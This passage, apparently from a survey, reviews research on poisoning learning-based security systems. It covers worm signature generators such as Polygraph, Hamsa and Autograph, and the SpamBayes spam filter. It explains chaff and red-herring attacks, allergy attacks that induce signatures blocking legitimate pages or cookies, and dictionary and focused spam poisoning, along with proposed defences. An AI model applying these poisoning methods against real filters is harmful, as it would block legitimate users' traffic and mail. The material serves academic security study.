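The attack is easier if the attacker can also get harmless flows into the suspicious pool. Newsome and colleagues called such flows chaff, meaning traffic sent only to distort what the system learns. Chaff can contain all the spurious tokens and none of the invariants, because the attacker does not care whether a filter later blocks it. It makes the spurious tokens look more typical of worms and the invariants less so. If half the suspicious pool is chaff, the ten tokens in the Apache-Knacker example can appear in up to about 17% of legitimate requests instead of 7%. The worm copies can even omit the spurious tokens.

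An attacker could also target the innocuous pool by sending harmless requests that contain the worm's invariants before releasing the worm. If these requests entered the pool, any signature that caught the worm would seem to cause false positives, and the learner might reject it. Polygraph's designers had foreseen this and proposed filling the pool with old traffic, recorded before the attacker could have known about the flaw the worm exploits and therefore about the invariants.

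Old traffic recordings do not stop an attacker who plans further ahead. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who has no exploit yet can invent a set of strings and send harmless requests containing them. Once a suitable flaw is found, the worm can use those strings in a correlated outlier attack. Strings that do not otherwise occur in normal traffic work best, because the attacker can better estimate how common they are in the innocuous pool. They supported this attack with the same mathematics as the correlated outlier attack and reported no separate experiment.

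### Hamsa and LISABETH

Hamsa, a rival generator by Li and colleagues, was much less vulnerable to random red herrings than Polygraph. Newsome and colleagues report that with 400 spurious tokens, p = 0.995 and 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of worms and Polygraph missed 70%. Hamsa stops adding tokens once the signature matches few enough innocuous flows, so it leaves out most of the spurious tokens. A 5% miss rate corresponds to about ten spurious tokens in the signature, since 0.995^10 is about 0.95.

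Hamsa's mathematical guarantee applies only to worm flows in the suspicious pool, not to copies that the worm sends later, as Newsome and colleagues noted. Li and colleagues wrote that they could give bounds for all the worm's copies if the learner's samples were drawn at random from them. A worm that drops tokens as it spreads violates that assumption, because its later copies differ from its earlier ones.

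The simplest dropped red herring attack would fail against Hamsa if the attacker could not predict which of many equally good tokens Hamsa would pick. The attacker can control the choice by adding chaff flows that make some spurious tokens more common than others. According to Newsome and colleagues, an attacker who adds n such flows can force Hamsa to relearn up to n times.

*LISABETH* (Cavallaro, Lanzi et al., 2008) describes a similar attack that makes Hamsa fail completely. The worm sends real copies containing both the real invariants and 20 fake ones, along with harmless flows containing only the fake ones. Each fake invariant then appears in more suspicious flows than any real one. Hamsa gives priority to the tokens that appear in the most suspicious flows, so it chooses fake invariants every time. The attacker controls the order in which Hamsa chooses them by sending a few more harmless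 flows, one with only the first fake invariant, one with the first two, and so on.

Cavallaro and colleagues tested the attack on their own implementation of Hamsa, which produced a signature made up entirely of fake invariants. The worm could then leave them out and escape detection every time. The attack requires harmless flows in the suspicious pool, so a sound initial classifier would prevent it, but would not prevent a red herring attack that uses only real worms.

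The LISABETH generator tries many combinations of tokens instead of adding the best one at each step. It keeps a combination if it covers enough of the suspicious pool and matches few enough innocuous flows. Some of the resulting signatures may contain fake invariants, but at least one should contain only real ones. LISABETH accepted signatures that matched up to 1.875% of innocuous flows, though the average in the tests was 0.095%. Perdisci and colleagues considered 1% intolerable.

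Cavallaro and colleagues claimed that LISABETH resists every attack that poisons the suspicious pool, as long as the worm has invariants. This seems too strong, because an attacker could send so many harmless flows that the real invariants no longer appear in enough of the pool's flows to qualify. To make poisoning harder, Cavallaro and colleagues proposed accepting only a few flows from each source address, which would force infected machines to coordinate their choice of fake invariants.

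### Finding out which bytes matter

Newsome and colleagues argued that defenders should stop treating worm samples as meaningless strings of bytes. Researchers had begun to build semantic analysis systems, which run the vulnerable server, monitor it as an attack takes control and identify which parts of the request caused the damage. This goes further than using taint analysis to label flows, because it also identifies what belongs in the signature. A spurious token has no effect on the exploit, so the system can ignore it. The signature can also describe conditions that no list of tokens can express, such as the minimum field length needed to overflow a buffer.

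The drawback of semantic analysis is that every monitoring point has to run the vulnerable software. A byte-pattern learner can instead run at the edge of a network and monitor traffic for thousands of machines. Li and colleagues had chosen that position for Hamsa because few copies of a worm circulate early in an outbreak, so any single machine is unlikely to receive one in time to respond. Semantic analysis may therefore take longer to produce a first signature, although it protects the signature's content.

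### What no pattern learner can avoid

Dawn Song, who co-wrote both Polygraph and *Paragraph*, later studied whether a better learning algorithm could solve the problem. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved lower bounds on the number of mistakes an attacker can force on any learner that extracts byte patterns.

In their model, an exploit has n invariants, and the correct signature requires all of them. For each invariant, the attacker supplies decoys that seem to the learner just as likely to belong in the signature. Each invariant and its decoys form a "reflecting set" of r tokens, so there are r^n possible signatures. The learner classifies one flow at a time, then learns the correct label and may update its signature before the next flow arrives.

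Venkataraman and colleagues showed that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least n log₂ r mistakes, where n is the number of invariants and r is the number of tokens in each invariant's reflecting set. Suppose a reflecting set has eight tokens, and the attacker sends a flow containing four of them along with every token from the other sets. If the learner calls the flow a worm, the real invariant may be among the four missing tokens, and if it calls the flow legitimate, the real invariant may be among the four present. In the worst case the learner is wrong, and its mistake only narrows the eight candidates to four. Two more mistakes narrow them to one, and the attacker can repeat the process for each invariant. A learner that makes random choices can at best halve the number of mistakes on average.

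The bounds grow much larger for a learner that must avoid one type of error altogether. The last column gives an example with five invariants and 80 decoys for each, or 400 decoys in all:

| Errors the learner must avoid | Mistakes the attacker can force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither type in particular | n log r, of either type | About 32 |
| False positives | n(r − 1) missed worms | 400 |
| False negatives | r^n − 1 blocked legitimate flows | About 3.5 billion |

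The middle row matches the dropped red herring attack. A conjunction signature keeps false positives low by requiring every token that might be an invariant, but each missed worm may eliminate only one decoy. Avoiding false negatives is harder still, because legitimate flows provide less information than worm copies. Every worm copy contains all the invariants, so the learner can rule out any token that a copy lacks, but it can infer from a legitimate flow only that at least one invariant is missing.

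These results assume that every label is correct, so using taint analysis only for labelling does not overcome them. More complicated signatures do not help either, because the proof holds whatever rule the learner uses. The attacker has to know which algorithm the learner uses, but not necessarily how the defenders have tuned it. Venkataraman and colleagues extended the argument to systems that use other properties an attacker can manipulate. Their example was COVERS, a system described in Liang and Sekar's *Fast and Automated Generation of Attack Signatures* (2005) and designed to generate signatures from attacks in progress.

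The model also assumes that the correct signature stays fixed, so an algorithm that learns from its mistakes can eventually find it. Winnow, an existing algorithm that Newsome and colleagues had suggested investigating in 2006, makes at most about n(log r + log n) mistakes, or 43 in the example. Even if the learner made only the minimum of 32 mistakes, and all were missed worms, the earlier spread model would give about 31,000 infected machines. That is a tenth as many as with dropped red herrings but six times as many as with no attack.

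The bounds are weaker when the invariants rarely appear together in normal traffic. Venkataraman and colleagues considered a learner that has to judge only worms and the kinds of legitimate traffic that regularly occur, instead of every flow an attacker could invent. For learners that add up weighted tokens and compare the total with a threshold, the minimum number of mistakes falls to the logarithm of r to base 1/d, where r is the number of decoys for each invariant and d is the largest fraction of the invariants that appear together in normal traffic. With ten invariants, 80 decoys for each and d at one half, that is about 6 mistakes instead of 63. A learner may not achieve this minimum, and the labels must still be almost entirely correct.

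Apache-Knacker is a poor candidate for this escape because most of its invariants are ordinary parts of a web request. A later thesis, *ERASER*, describes a generator for more favourable cases, which looks for strings that appear in every copy of the worm but rarely in normal traffic. It learns in such a way that each successful evasion reveals a significant amount about the real invariants. *ERASER* reports high accuracy against red herring and correlated outlier attacks, in tests that combined real and synthetic worms with traffic from a large Internet provider and a smaller network.

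## Making a signature generator block legitimate traffic

Most of the attacks on Polygraph helped a worm get through. Chung and Mok (2006) described one that blocks legitimate traffic instead. Their paper, *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, was presented at the same conference as Newsome and colleagues' *Paragraph*. It showed that an outsider could make a signature generator write signatures for ordinary requests, so that the network's own filter turns legitimate users away. This allergy attack can work without a worm. A correlated outlier attack can also block chosen traffic, but it has to start from a real worm.

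Singh, Estan and colleagues had already warned of this danger in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (2004), which introduced a signature generator called EarlyBird. Chung and Mok quote that warning, but they found no published system designed to resist such an attack, and nobody had demonstrated the attack.

### How Autograph picks its byte strings

Chung and Mok chose Autograph for their demonstration, partly because it was one of the few generators they could obtain. Autograph marks machines as scanners when too many of their connection attempts fail, then fills its suspicious pool with connections from those machines.

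To find signatures, Autograph cuts these flows into blocks. Kim and Karp made the block boundaries depend on the content because, with fixed-length blocks, a worm could shift all the later blocks by inserting one extra byte. Autograph slides a window a few bytes wide along the flow and computes a number from the bytes inside it. If that number leaves a preset remainder when divided by *a*, the block ends there. In random data this happens about once every *a* bytes, so *a* sets the average block length. Autograph ignores any boundary that would make a block shorter than a second setting, *m*.

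Autograph discards blocks that come from only one source address, since these usually came from faulty machines. It makes the block found in the most flows its first signature, sets those flows aside, and repeats this until its signatures cover a chosen share of the pool. An administrator can also keep a blacklist of strings, and Autograph drops any candidate signature that lies wholly inside one of them.

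### The two steps of the attack

First, the attacker gets some machines marked as scanners. These machines can try to connect to random addresses, or send connection requests with a combination of flags that never occurs in normal traffic. Most networks reject such requests, and Autograph counts each rejection as a failed connection.

Second, the same machines connect to real servers in the network and send the request that the attacker wants blocked. The request is harmless, but Autograph puts it in the suspicious pool, finds that its content blocks are common there, and publishes them as signatures.

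An attacker can get around a blacklist by sending a fragment of a legitimate request that crosses a block boundary. Suppose that Autograph normally splits the request "GET /library/hours HTTP/1.1" after the second slash, and that the administrator has blacklisted both halves. The attacker sends only "ary/hours HTTP/1.1". If the minimum block length is eight bytes, Autograph cannot end a block after "ary/", so the block continues past the usual boundary. The resulting block is not contained in either blacklisted half, and it matches every real request for that page. An attacker who does not know where the boundaries are can send many random pieces of the request and rely on some crossing one.

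Chung and Mok tested this harder case. They targeted requests for three pages on their department's website, as Internet Explorer would send them, and blacklisted all the blocks from those requests and from requests for five related pages. Two attacking machines, the fewest that Autograph's single-source rule allows, each sent the same 30 random pieces over 50 connections per piece. Chung and Mok tried pieces of 40 to 160 bytes and a range of settings for *a* and *m*, and ran ten rounds for each combination. When the pieces were at least as long as the minimum block, at least eight of the ten rounds produced one or more signatures, any of which would have blocked the target request.

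Chung and Mok found that many of the signatures matched, and so would have blocked, every web request sent by Internet Explorer, presumably because their pieces came from headers that the browser always includes. Users of other browsers would mostly have been unaffected.

Chung and Mok measured the damage by counting signatures, since no real users lost access. They recorded the traffic at the two attacking machines and fed it to Autograph afterwards, so the suspicious pool contained none of the scans and small worm outbreaks that a live network would add. They argued that an attacker could overwhelm this extra traffic with 20 machines, each making 200 connections per piece, which would put 4,000 copies of each piece in the pool.

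### Why accurate detection is not enough

Autograph was the only system that Chung and Mok attacked in practice in 2006. They analysed eight others on paper, including these:

| System | What makes traffic suspicious | What the signature matches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | It arrives at a honeypot | The longest string that the captured flows share | Vulnerable |
| EarlyBird | A 40-byte string travels between many sources and destinations | That string | Vulnerable |
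| TaintCheck | Data from the network takes control of a program | Three bytes of the address it makes the program jump to | Vulnerable, but harder to attack |
| FLIPS | Its bytes are unusual, and a server catches injected code | Requests similar to a stored one | Vulnerable, but harder to attack |
| Vigilante | Data from the network takes control of a program, or injected code tries to run | Input that would drive the program to the same point | Not vulnerable |

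Chung and Mok traced the weakness to generators that extract a signature without analyzing what the bytes do in an attack. EarlyBird, for example, will publish any string that is common and widely spread, even if it is harmless.

The attack is also easier if the detector makes mistakes, because the attacker can then fill the suspicious pool with harmless traffic. Separating detection from signature extraction helps the attacker too, since the two steps can use different features of the traffic. Autograph flags a flow based on its sender's failed connections but builds the signature from the flow's content, so an attacker can make enough failed connections to be flagged and then send any content they choose.

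An attacker could make FLIPS, a system Locasto, Wang and colleagues presented in 2005, block legitimate requests even when its alarm is genuine. A network monitor stores requests with an unusual mix of bytes, and a separate mechanism on the server catches injected code. FLIPS then compares that code with the stored requests and makes the most similar request its signature. In the attack Chung and Mok planned, the attacker adds 100 bytes of gibberish to a legitimate 475-byte request so that the monitor stores it. The attacker also sends a real exploit, with a copy of this 575-byte packet where the malicious code would normally go. The server correctly detects the exploit, but FLIPS picks the stored packet as the signature.

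FLIPS measures similarity as twice the length of the longest shared string, divided by the combined length of the two requests. For the legitimate request and the new signature, the similarity is 2 × 475 / (475 + 575), or 0.90. This is well above the threshold for blocking, so the filter drops the legitimate request from then on.

### Checking signatures against normal traffic

An obvious defense is to store a corpus of normal traffic and reject any new signature that matches too much of it, as Polygraph and Hamsa already did with their innocuous pools. Chung and Mok first objected to the memory and time this would take, but in *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007) they gave a more fundamental objection. A corpus contains only past traffic, and normal traffic is so varied that many signatures can each match very little of it.

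They measured the damage with a version of PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them. In their model, a visitor starts at a site's home page. After each page the visitor follows a random link with probability 0.85 and otherwise leaves. A page's local rank, PR, is the number of times the visitor can expect to view it in one session. The broken link probability is the chance that the visitor clicks on a link to a blocked page before leaving:

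broken link probability = sum of 0.85 × PR(j) / L(j)

The sum covers every link from an available page j to a blocked page, and L(j) is the number of links on page j. The ranks come from a fresh calculation in which blocked pages have a rank of zero.

Suppose a software company will publish a security patch on 14 March at an address containing "/2007/03/14/". The day before, an attacker causes the company's signature generator to propose that string as a signature. The corpus holds 100,000 requests from February. None contains the string, so the signature passes the check with a false positive rate of zero.

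On 14 March the company's home page links to the patch and nine other pages, each of which links only back to the home page. A visitor's first click hits the blocked page with probability 0.85/10, or 8.5%. Since visitors can return and choose again, the model predicts 2.86 views of the home page per session, and the broken link probability is 0.085 × 2.86, or about 24%. The model treats all links as equally attractive, so it understates the harm to people who came for the patch, none of whom can get it.

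### Blocking tomorrow's pages

Chung and Mok called this a type II allergy attack. Singh and colleagues had also foreseen a version of it, in which the attacker knows what an unreleased document will contain. The attacker often does not need inside knowledge, because many sites put predictable dates or serial numbers in their web addresses.

To see how well dates would work, Chung and Mok ran a program that followed the links on CNN.com twice a day from 16 February to 9 March 2007. They calculated the effect of five signatures such as "/02/24/", one for each day from 24 to 28 February. Before its date, each signature had a broken link probability of zero. By 9 a.m. on that date, the probability was above 6%, and on weekdays it reached as much as 12%. By noon it was up to 20%.

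An old corpus makes the attack stronger, because the attacker can also use dates that have already passed but are too recent to appear in the corpus. Against a corpus one week old, seven signatures immediately gave a broken link probability of 25% to 30%. Amazon's site was even more exposed, because it gave each visitor a cookie (data that the browser returns with every request) containing a time value that changed at least once a week. If the corpus was more than a week old, signatures for all the values in use would block almost every page.

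A fresh corpus limits the allergy attack but makes it easier for an attacker to plant a coming worm's invariants in the innocuous pool, which is why Polygraph's designers had recommended old traffic. Collecting traffic over a longer period does not resolve this conflict. A date that appears in 20% of today's requests and in none from the previous 30 days averages only 0.65% over the 31 days, which is below the 1% limit that Hamsa used.

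### Many signatures that each block a little

In a type III allergy attack, the attacker induces many signatures, each matching so little normal traffic that it passes the check. Together they can block most of a site. The attack does not depend on change over time.

Large websites suit this attack because few visitors view any given page, apart from the most popular ones. With a limit of 1% per signature, Chung and Mok calculated that 50 signatures for less popular CNN pages would raise the probability of a broken link above 25%, and 100 would raise it to about 60%. Searches are also spread across many terms. The most common term in early 2007, "myspace", made up 1.07% of searches in the figures they used, and the next made up 0.64%. An attacker could therefore block all searches for almost any term, including the name of a presidential candidate.

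Google's identification cookie contained a 16-digit hexadecimal number that was different for each user. A set of 256 signatures, one for each possible value of the first two digits, would cover every user. Chung and Mok collected a million of these cookies in ten batches and found that each value appeared in between 0.33% and 0.47% of a batch. Each signature would therefore pass a 1% check, but the full set would block virtually all requests to Google.

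The calculations assume that the attacker can obtain any signature that passes the check. To test this, Chung and Mok launched the date, unpopular-page and Google cookie attacks against a slightly modified copy of Polygraph and their own version of Hamsa. They concluded from the analysis and these experiments that the advanced attacks would block 10% to 100% of requests to the three sites. They did not attack the sites themselves, and they based the CNN percentages on a model of a visitor rather than on recorded visits.

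### The remaining defences and their costs

A stricter limit weakens some of these attacks. At 0.01%, the probability of a broken link would be below 2% even with 1,000 signatures for CNN pages. But a strict limit also makes it easier to protect a worm by poisoning the corpus, since a little planted traffic is enough to get the worm's true signature rejected. Defenders cannot set the limit much below 0.01%, because in the traffic that Perdisci and colleagues recorded, their worm's true invariants already matched 0.007% of legitimate flows.

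Defenders could instead limit the total share of normal traffic that all active signatures match. That would stop a large set of signatures that each match little traffic, but an attacker might use up the limit and leave no room for the signature of a real worm. Rechecking signatures against current traffic would catch the date attack, though only after it had begun to block legitimate users.

Human review would catch some bad signatures but lose the speed that automatic generation was supposed to provide. Chung and Mok expected administrators to switch off a system that needed approval for every signature. Comparing candidate signatures across many networks, as Kim and Karp had suggested, fails if the attacker targets all the networks at once.

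The most promising defence is the semantic analysis that Newsome and colleagues favoured, which ties each signature to the flaw the worm exploits. Vigilante is the only system that Chung and Mok judged safe. It works out the conditions an input must meet to steer the program the same way a detected attack did, and blocks only input that meets them. A harmless request does not meet these conditions, however often the attacker sends it. Chung and Mok based their judgement on Vigilante's design and did not test the system.

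To provide this protection, Vigilante and similar systems need a detector on a host, with a separate version for each type of host, so a network with both Windows and Linux machines needs at least two. The detectors can need more computing resources than older machines have, and generating a signature usually takes longer than generating one from byte patterns alone.

*Fast and Black-box Exploit Detection and Signature Generation* (2008) proposed a way to avoid tracking data through a running program, the step that takes the most computation. The method finds byte strings in a packet that look like injected jump addresses, replaces them with random values and sends the altered packet to the vulnerable program. If the packet contained an exploit, the program will probably crash, and details of the crash help to build the signature. Defenders still have to run a copy of the vulnerable program.

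## The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

An attacker can also make an email filter block legitimate messages. Newsome and colleagues had suggested using a correlated outlier attack for this but did not try it. Nelson and colleagues tested a broader attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their attacker sends spam that contains an entire dictionary. After SpamBayes trains on enough of these emails, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and misfiles legitimate mail. A spammer gains from this if users get tired of losing mail and turn the filter off.

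### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits the header and body of each message into tokens and gives every token a score between 0 (typical of ham) and 1 (typical of spam). The raw score of a token w compares how common it is in the two kinds of training mail:

P(w) = share of spam containing w ÷ (share of spam containing w + share of ham containing w)

A word that appears in 2% of spam and 6% of ham has a spam score of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.06), or 0.25. SpamBayes counts the messages that contain the word, so repeating it within a message doesn't change its score.

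The raw score is unreliable for rare words. A word that has appeared once, in a spam message, would get a score of 1. SpamBayes therefore uses a correction proposed by Gary Robinson, which pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value:

f(w) = (s × x + N(w) × P(w)) ÷ (s + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score assumed for an unknown word, and s is the weight of that assumption, measured in messages. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, the word that appeared in one spam message gets a score of 0.75.

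To judge a new message, SpamBayes ignores tokens with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. From the rest it takes the 150 that lie furthest from 0.5, or all of them if there are fewer. It then combines their scores by Fisher's method, which statisticians use to pool the results of independent tests. For n tokens, it calculates

H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 × the sum of ln f(w))

where χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. H is the probability that n random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a smaller product than the n token scores. It is close to 1 when the tokens look like spam. SpamBayes calculates a second number, S, in the same way but with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w), so S is close to 1 when the tokens look like ham. The message's score is

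I = (1 + H − S) ÷ 2

By default, SpamBayes marks a message as ham if its score is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as unsure in between. When a message has strong evidence of both ham and spam, H and S are both near 0, so its score is about 0.5 and SpamBayes marks it as unsure.

### The contamination assumption

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can get emails into the victim's training data, and called this the "contamination assumption". The attacker writes only the bodies of these emails, and the filter trains on all of them as spam.

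In the main scenario, an organisation trains one filter on the mail of all its users, so the attacker can send attack emails to any of them. A personal filter should be about as vulnerable. Keeping the attack emails out of the ham pool weakens the attacker.

The paper did not consider users who inspect their training mail and remove suspicious messages. Barreno, a co-author, argued in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008) that only the most sophisticated users would know which spam might damage a filter. An attacker could also adjust the emails to get past simple checks on size or vocabulary.

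### How 100 emails change the scores

Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and then trains on 100 attack emails that each contain every word in the table. For illustration, x is 0.5 and s is 1.

| Where the word appeared before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ham, 50 spam | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 50 ham, 5 spam | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 5 ham, no spam | 0.08 | 0.95 |
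| Nowhere | 0.50 | Over 0.99 |

The second and third words change from evidence of ham to evidence of spam. The attack emails outnumber the third word's earlier appearances by 20 to one. The common word in the first row had appeared often enough before the attack to remain evidence of ham. The last row covers words that had never appeared before the attack, which the filter would normally ignore but now treats as almost certain signs of spam.

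Rare words therefore account for most of the attack's effect. Suppose a legitimate message has 20 tokens that count towards its score, ten like the word in the first row and ten like the word in the third. The attack raises its score from almost exactly 0 to about 0.92, and SpamBayes marks it as spam. With fifteen common words and five rare ones, the message would score about 0.34 after the attack and be marked as unsure.

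### Why the ideal attack email contains every word

Nelson and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker has some idea of which words the victim's next legitimate message will contain, and wants to write the email that most raises that message's expected spam score.

Their solution relies on two properties of SpamBayes. Adding a word to an attack email does not change the score of any other word, and raising a token's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. They stated the second property without giving a proof. An extra word therefore cannot hurt the attacker, and it helps if it appears in the victim's mail. An attacker who knows nothing about that mail should include every possible word.

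Leaving a word out of the attack emails slightly lowers its spam score. The emails add to the total amount of spam, so the word appears in a smaller share of it than before. In the example, the common word's score would drop from 0.092 to 0.090.

An email can't contain every possible string, so the attacker uses a dictionary of the victim's language as an approximation. An attacker who knows more can use a shorter list. If the attacker knows the exact message to block, the words in that message are enough. Nelson and colleagues called this the focused attack.

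### What the experiment measured

Nelson and colleagues took their mail from a collection of 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages prepared for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The ham came from the energy company Enron, whose email became public after its collapse. The organisers added the spam and took care that it did not differ from the ham in some obvious, artificial way.

The main test used 10,000 of these messages, half of them spam. Nelson and colleagues divided them into ten parts, trained SpamBayes on nine parts plus the attack emails, and tested it on the tenth. They repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They compared three versions of the attack:

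- The *Aspell attack* used the 98,568 words in the dictionary of a spelling checker.
- The *Usenet attack* used the 90,000 most common words in a sample of postings to Usenet, a system of online discussion groups.
- The *optimal attack* simulated an email containing every possible word.

With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training messages, the Usenet attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham. It did considerably more damage than the Aspell attack, although its word list was shorter. About 61,000 words appear in both lists, and the other 29,000 or so in the Usenet list include slang and common misspellings that people use in email but dictionaries leave out. The optimal attack quickly made SpamBayes mark all ham as spam. None of the attacks had much effect on how SpamBayes classified real spam.

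Nelson and colleagues judged that at 1% most users would no longer benefit from the filter. They did not test this on users, but the arithmetic supports their judgment. If half of a user's mail is spam, 36% of ham is 18 of every 100 messages, and the user would have to look for those 18 among about 50 spam messages.

Barreno also reports tests with 2,000 training messages and with spam making up 75% or 90% of the mail, but these changes made little difference. According to the paper, the emails in the dictionary attacks had empty headers, while the dissertation describes them as having headers copied from real spam. Both report 36%, so either the headers mattered little or the two texts describe the same experiment and disagree about the headers.

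The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack emails were much longer than ordinary ones. Nelson and colleagues reported that at 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. These figures imply that an ordinary message contained about 290 tokens and that one Usenet attack email contained as many tokens as more than 300 ordinary messages. At 1% of messages, the attacker had written about three-quarters of the tokens in the training data.

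SpamBayes is vulnerable to such long emails because it doesn't limit how many scores one message can change. An email with 90,000 words adds one to each word's spam count, just as 90,000 one-word emails would. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect, but they thought defenders were more likely to notice the number of messages than their length.

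BogoFilter, another open-source filter, uses the same learning method as SpamBayes but splits messages into tokens differently. SpamAssassin also uses this method, but combines it with other tests. Nelson and colleagues expected the attack to work on both learners to some extent but tested neither. Barreno thought the overall effect on SpamAssassin might be small.

### Random words as a way past the filter

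For years, spammers had been adding innocent words to their messages to get those same messages delivered. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) wrote, "So far these tricks aren't working," and reported that his filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam.

The following year, however, Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* showed that adding common English words to spam could get it past SpamBayes. They took a short advertisement for spyware-removal software and made 1,000 versions of it for each number of added words they tested, from 10 to 400. SpamBayes had been trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages from public collections. With 50 common words added, it classified 984 of the 1,000 versions as unsure, and with 100 it classified 943 as ham. Words from a full dictionary were much less effective. A second filter, CRM114, caught every version in both tests.

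The result puzzled people on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list. Montanaro (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, expected common words to score between 0.4 and 0.6, so that SpamBayes would ignore most of them. In the same discussion, Epler (2004) looked up the 100 most common English words in his own filter's database and found that several were strong signs of spam. The best sign of ham among words in message bodies was "use", but 42% of the messages containing it were spam.

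Meyer (2004) objected that the spam and ham seemed to come from different collections and that the test message had almost no header, which deprived SpamBayes of much of its evidence. He repeated the test with public mail and then with his own. The table shows what SpamBayes did with 1,000 versions of the advertisement, each with 100 common words added:

| Test | Spam | Unsure | Ham |
|---|---|---|---|
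| Wittel and Wu, public mail | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| Meyer, public mail | 0 | 219 | 781 |
| Meyer, his own mail | 505 | 495 | 0 |

When Meyer trained SpamBayes on his own mail, it accepted no version of the advertisement as ham, regardless of how many words were added or which of three training methods he used. The evasion seems to have depended heavily on the training data. On public mail, the advertisement scored only 0.93 even without added words, which was already close to the cutoff for spam.

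Pitt (2004) gave another reason to expect the trick to wear off. Once enough spam contained common words, he wrote, further training would make them neutral or even "spammy". But spammy words also count against legitimate messages that contain them. Wittel and Wu had ended their paper by asking how retraining on this kind of spam would affect false positives.

### A forerunner from 2004

Stern, Mason and Shepherd had already measured this effect in March 2004, in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*. They added common words to spam to damage the filter, using a simple Bayesian classifier and a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. Each spam received 102 words, two of them in the subject line, picked at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words.

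The classifier still caught all the spam, but its precision (the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam) dropped from 84.7% to 67.1%. The number of legitimate messages it blocked therefore rose from about 87 to about 235. A version that discarded uninformative words did better, but its precision also dropped, from 94.5% to 84.5%.

The attack soon became known among filter developers. A SpamAssassin talk slide from 2004 called it "an attack that does work" and described it as making users train the filter on wordy spam until it tends to mark legitimate mail as spam.

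Stern and colleagues nevertheless doubted that anyone would carry out the attack. They had altered every spam in the collection, and thought that a real attack would need the cooperation of all the most active spammers. Each spammer would be tempted to leave out the common words, because spam without them would be more likely to reach readers. They also expected a filter with a long training history to change very slowly.

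The dictionary attack weakens both objections. One sender can write 100 emails without help. A long history protects the scores of common words, as the first row of the earlier table shows, but a rare word has little history even in a filter trained on 10,000 messages.

Stern and colleagues proposed that the filter rely less on words a stranger could easily guess were in the user's vocabulary, by moving their scores towards 0.5. This should work against a list of 1,000 common words but would probably do less against a list of 90,000, which covers many of the user's rarer words without the sender having to guess them. Private names and jargon missing from the list would still count as evidence of ham.

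### Did "Bayesian poisoning" exist?

By 2006, companies that sold spam filters disagreed about whether "Bayesian poisoning" worked. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that their opinions matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, said that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that it had little if any effect. Graham-Cumming also had an interest, since he worked on POPFile, another Bayesian filter.

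Part of the disagreement came from the word "poisoning". Graham-Cumming's article in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin (2006) used it for two types of attack. Type I attacks get spam delivered, and type II attacks cause false positives by making the filter treat innocent words as signs of spam. Most of his type I examples were evasion, since they left the filter unchanged. The only type II attack he reviewed was by Stern and colleagues.

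He also tested a new attack that did change the filter. It consisted of spam messages whose body was a single made-up word, such as "HLAHEJGE". The filter in his test trained on every message it received and estimated how typical a word was of spam from the share of spam messages that contained it. Each one-word message increased the spam total, which made every real spam word look slightly less typical.

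The attack worked, but Graham-Cumming had to send 341,700 one-word messages, 100 for each real spam in the test, to get 101 of the 3,417 real spams delivered. He noted that deleting rarely seen words from the filter's database would defeat the attack.

Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable", and called for more research. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2006. His own attack had needed hundreds of thousands of messages. The dictionary attack needed about 100, because each message contained tens of thousands of words.

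It also exposed a problem with his advice that filters should retrain regularly. He based this partly on Lowd and Meek's 2005 study of evasion, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. By his account, retraining stopped every attack in that study, even when the new training data contained poisoned messages. Those attacks tried to get spam through, and retraining on that spam teaches the filter to catch it. A dictionary attack relies on retraining to make the filter block legitimate mail.

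### How SpamBayes users responded

Justin Mason, who wrote the 2004 study with two others, told the SpamBayes mailing list about the new paper on 20 April 2008. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) said that the attack was very similar to the earlier one and that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. Spammers' incentives may partly explain this, because when a user turns off a filter, every spammer benefits, including those who did nothing to damage it.

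Mason also wondered how large the attack emails had to be. At nine bytes per word, including the space, a list of 90,000 words would take about 800 kilobytes. He suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. With a limit of 1,000, more than three times the average in the experiment, the attacker would need 90 emails to cover the Usenet list once and 9,000 to make each word appear 100 times. Neither Mason nor Nelson and colleagues tested such a limit.

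Mason thought it might be worth adding one of the paper's defences to SpamBayes. This defence measures how each message would affect the filter and excludes from training those that would do too much harm. Van Gasse (2008) replied eight days later that he already did something similar "intuitively" on the few occasions when he had to use Outlook and trained the filter by hand.

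## Blocking one chosen email, and the defences tested on SpamBayes

A dictionary attack damages the filter for all mail, so users soon notice it. An attacker who wants to block only one email can use the focused attack, which leaves most other mail alone. Nelson and colleagues gave the example of a contractor who wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching the customer. Before the bid arrives, the contractor sends the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably use, such as the names of competing companies, their products and their employees. The customer's filter trains on these emails as spam, so it counts those words as evidence of spam when the bid arrives.

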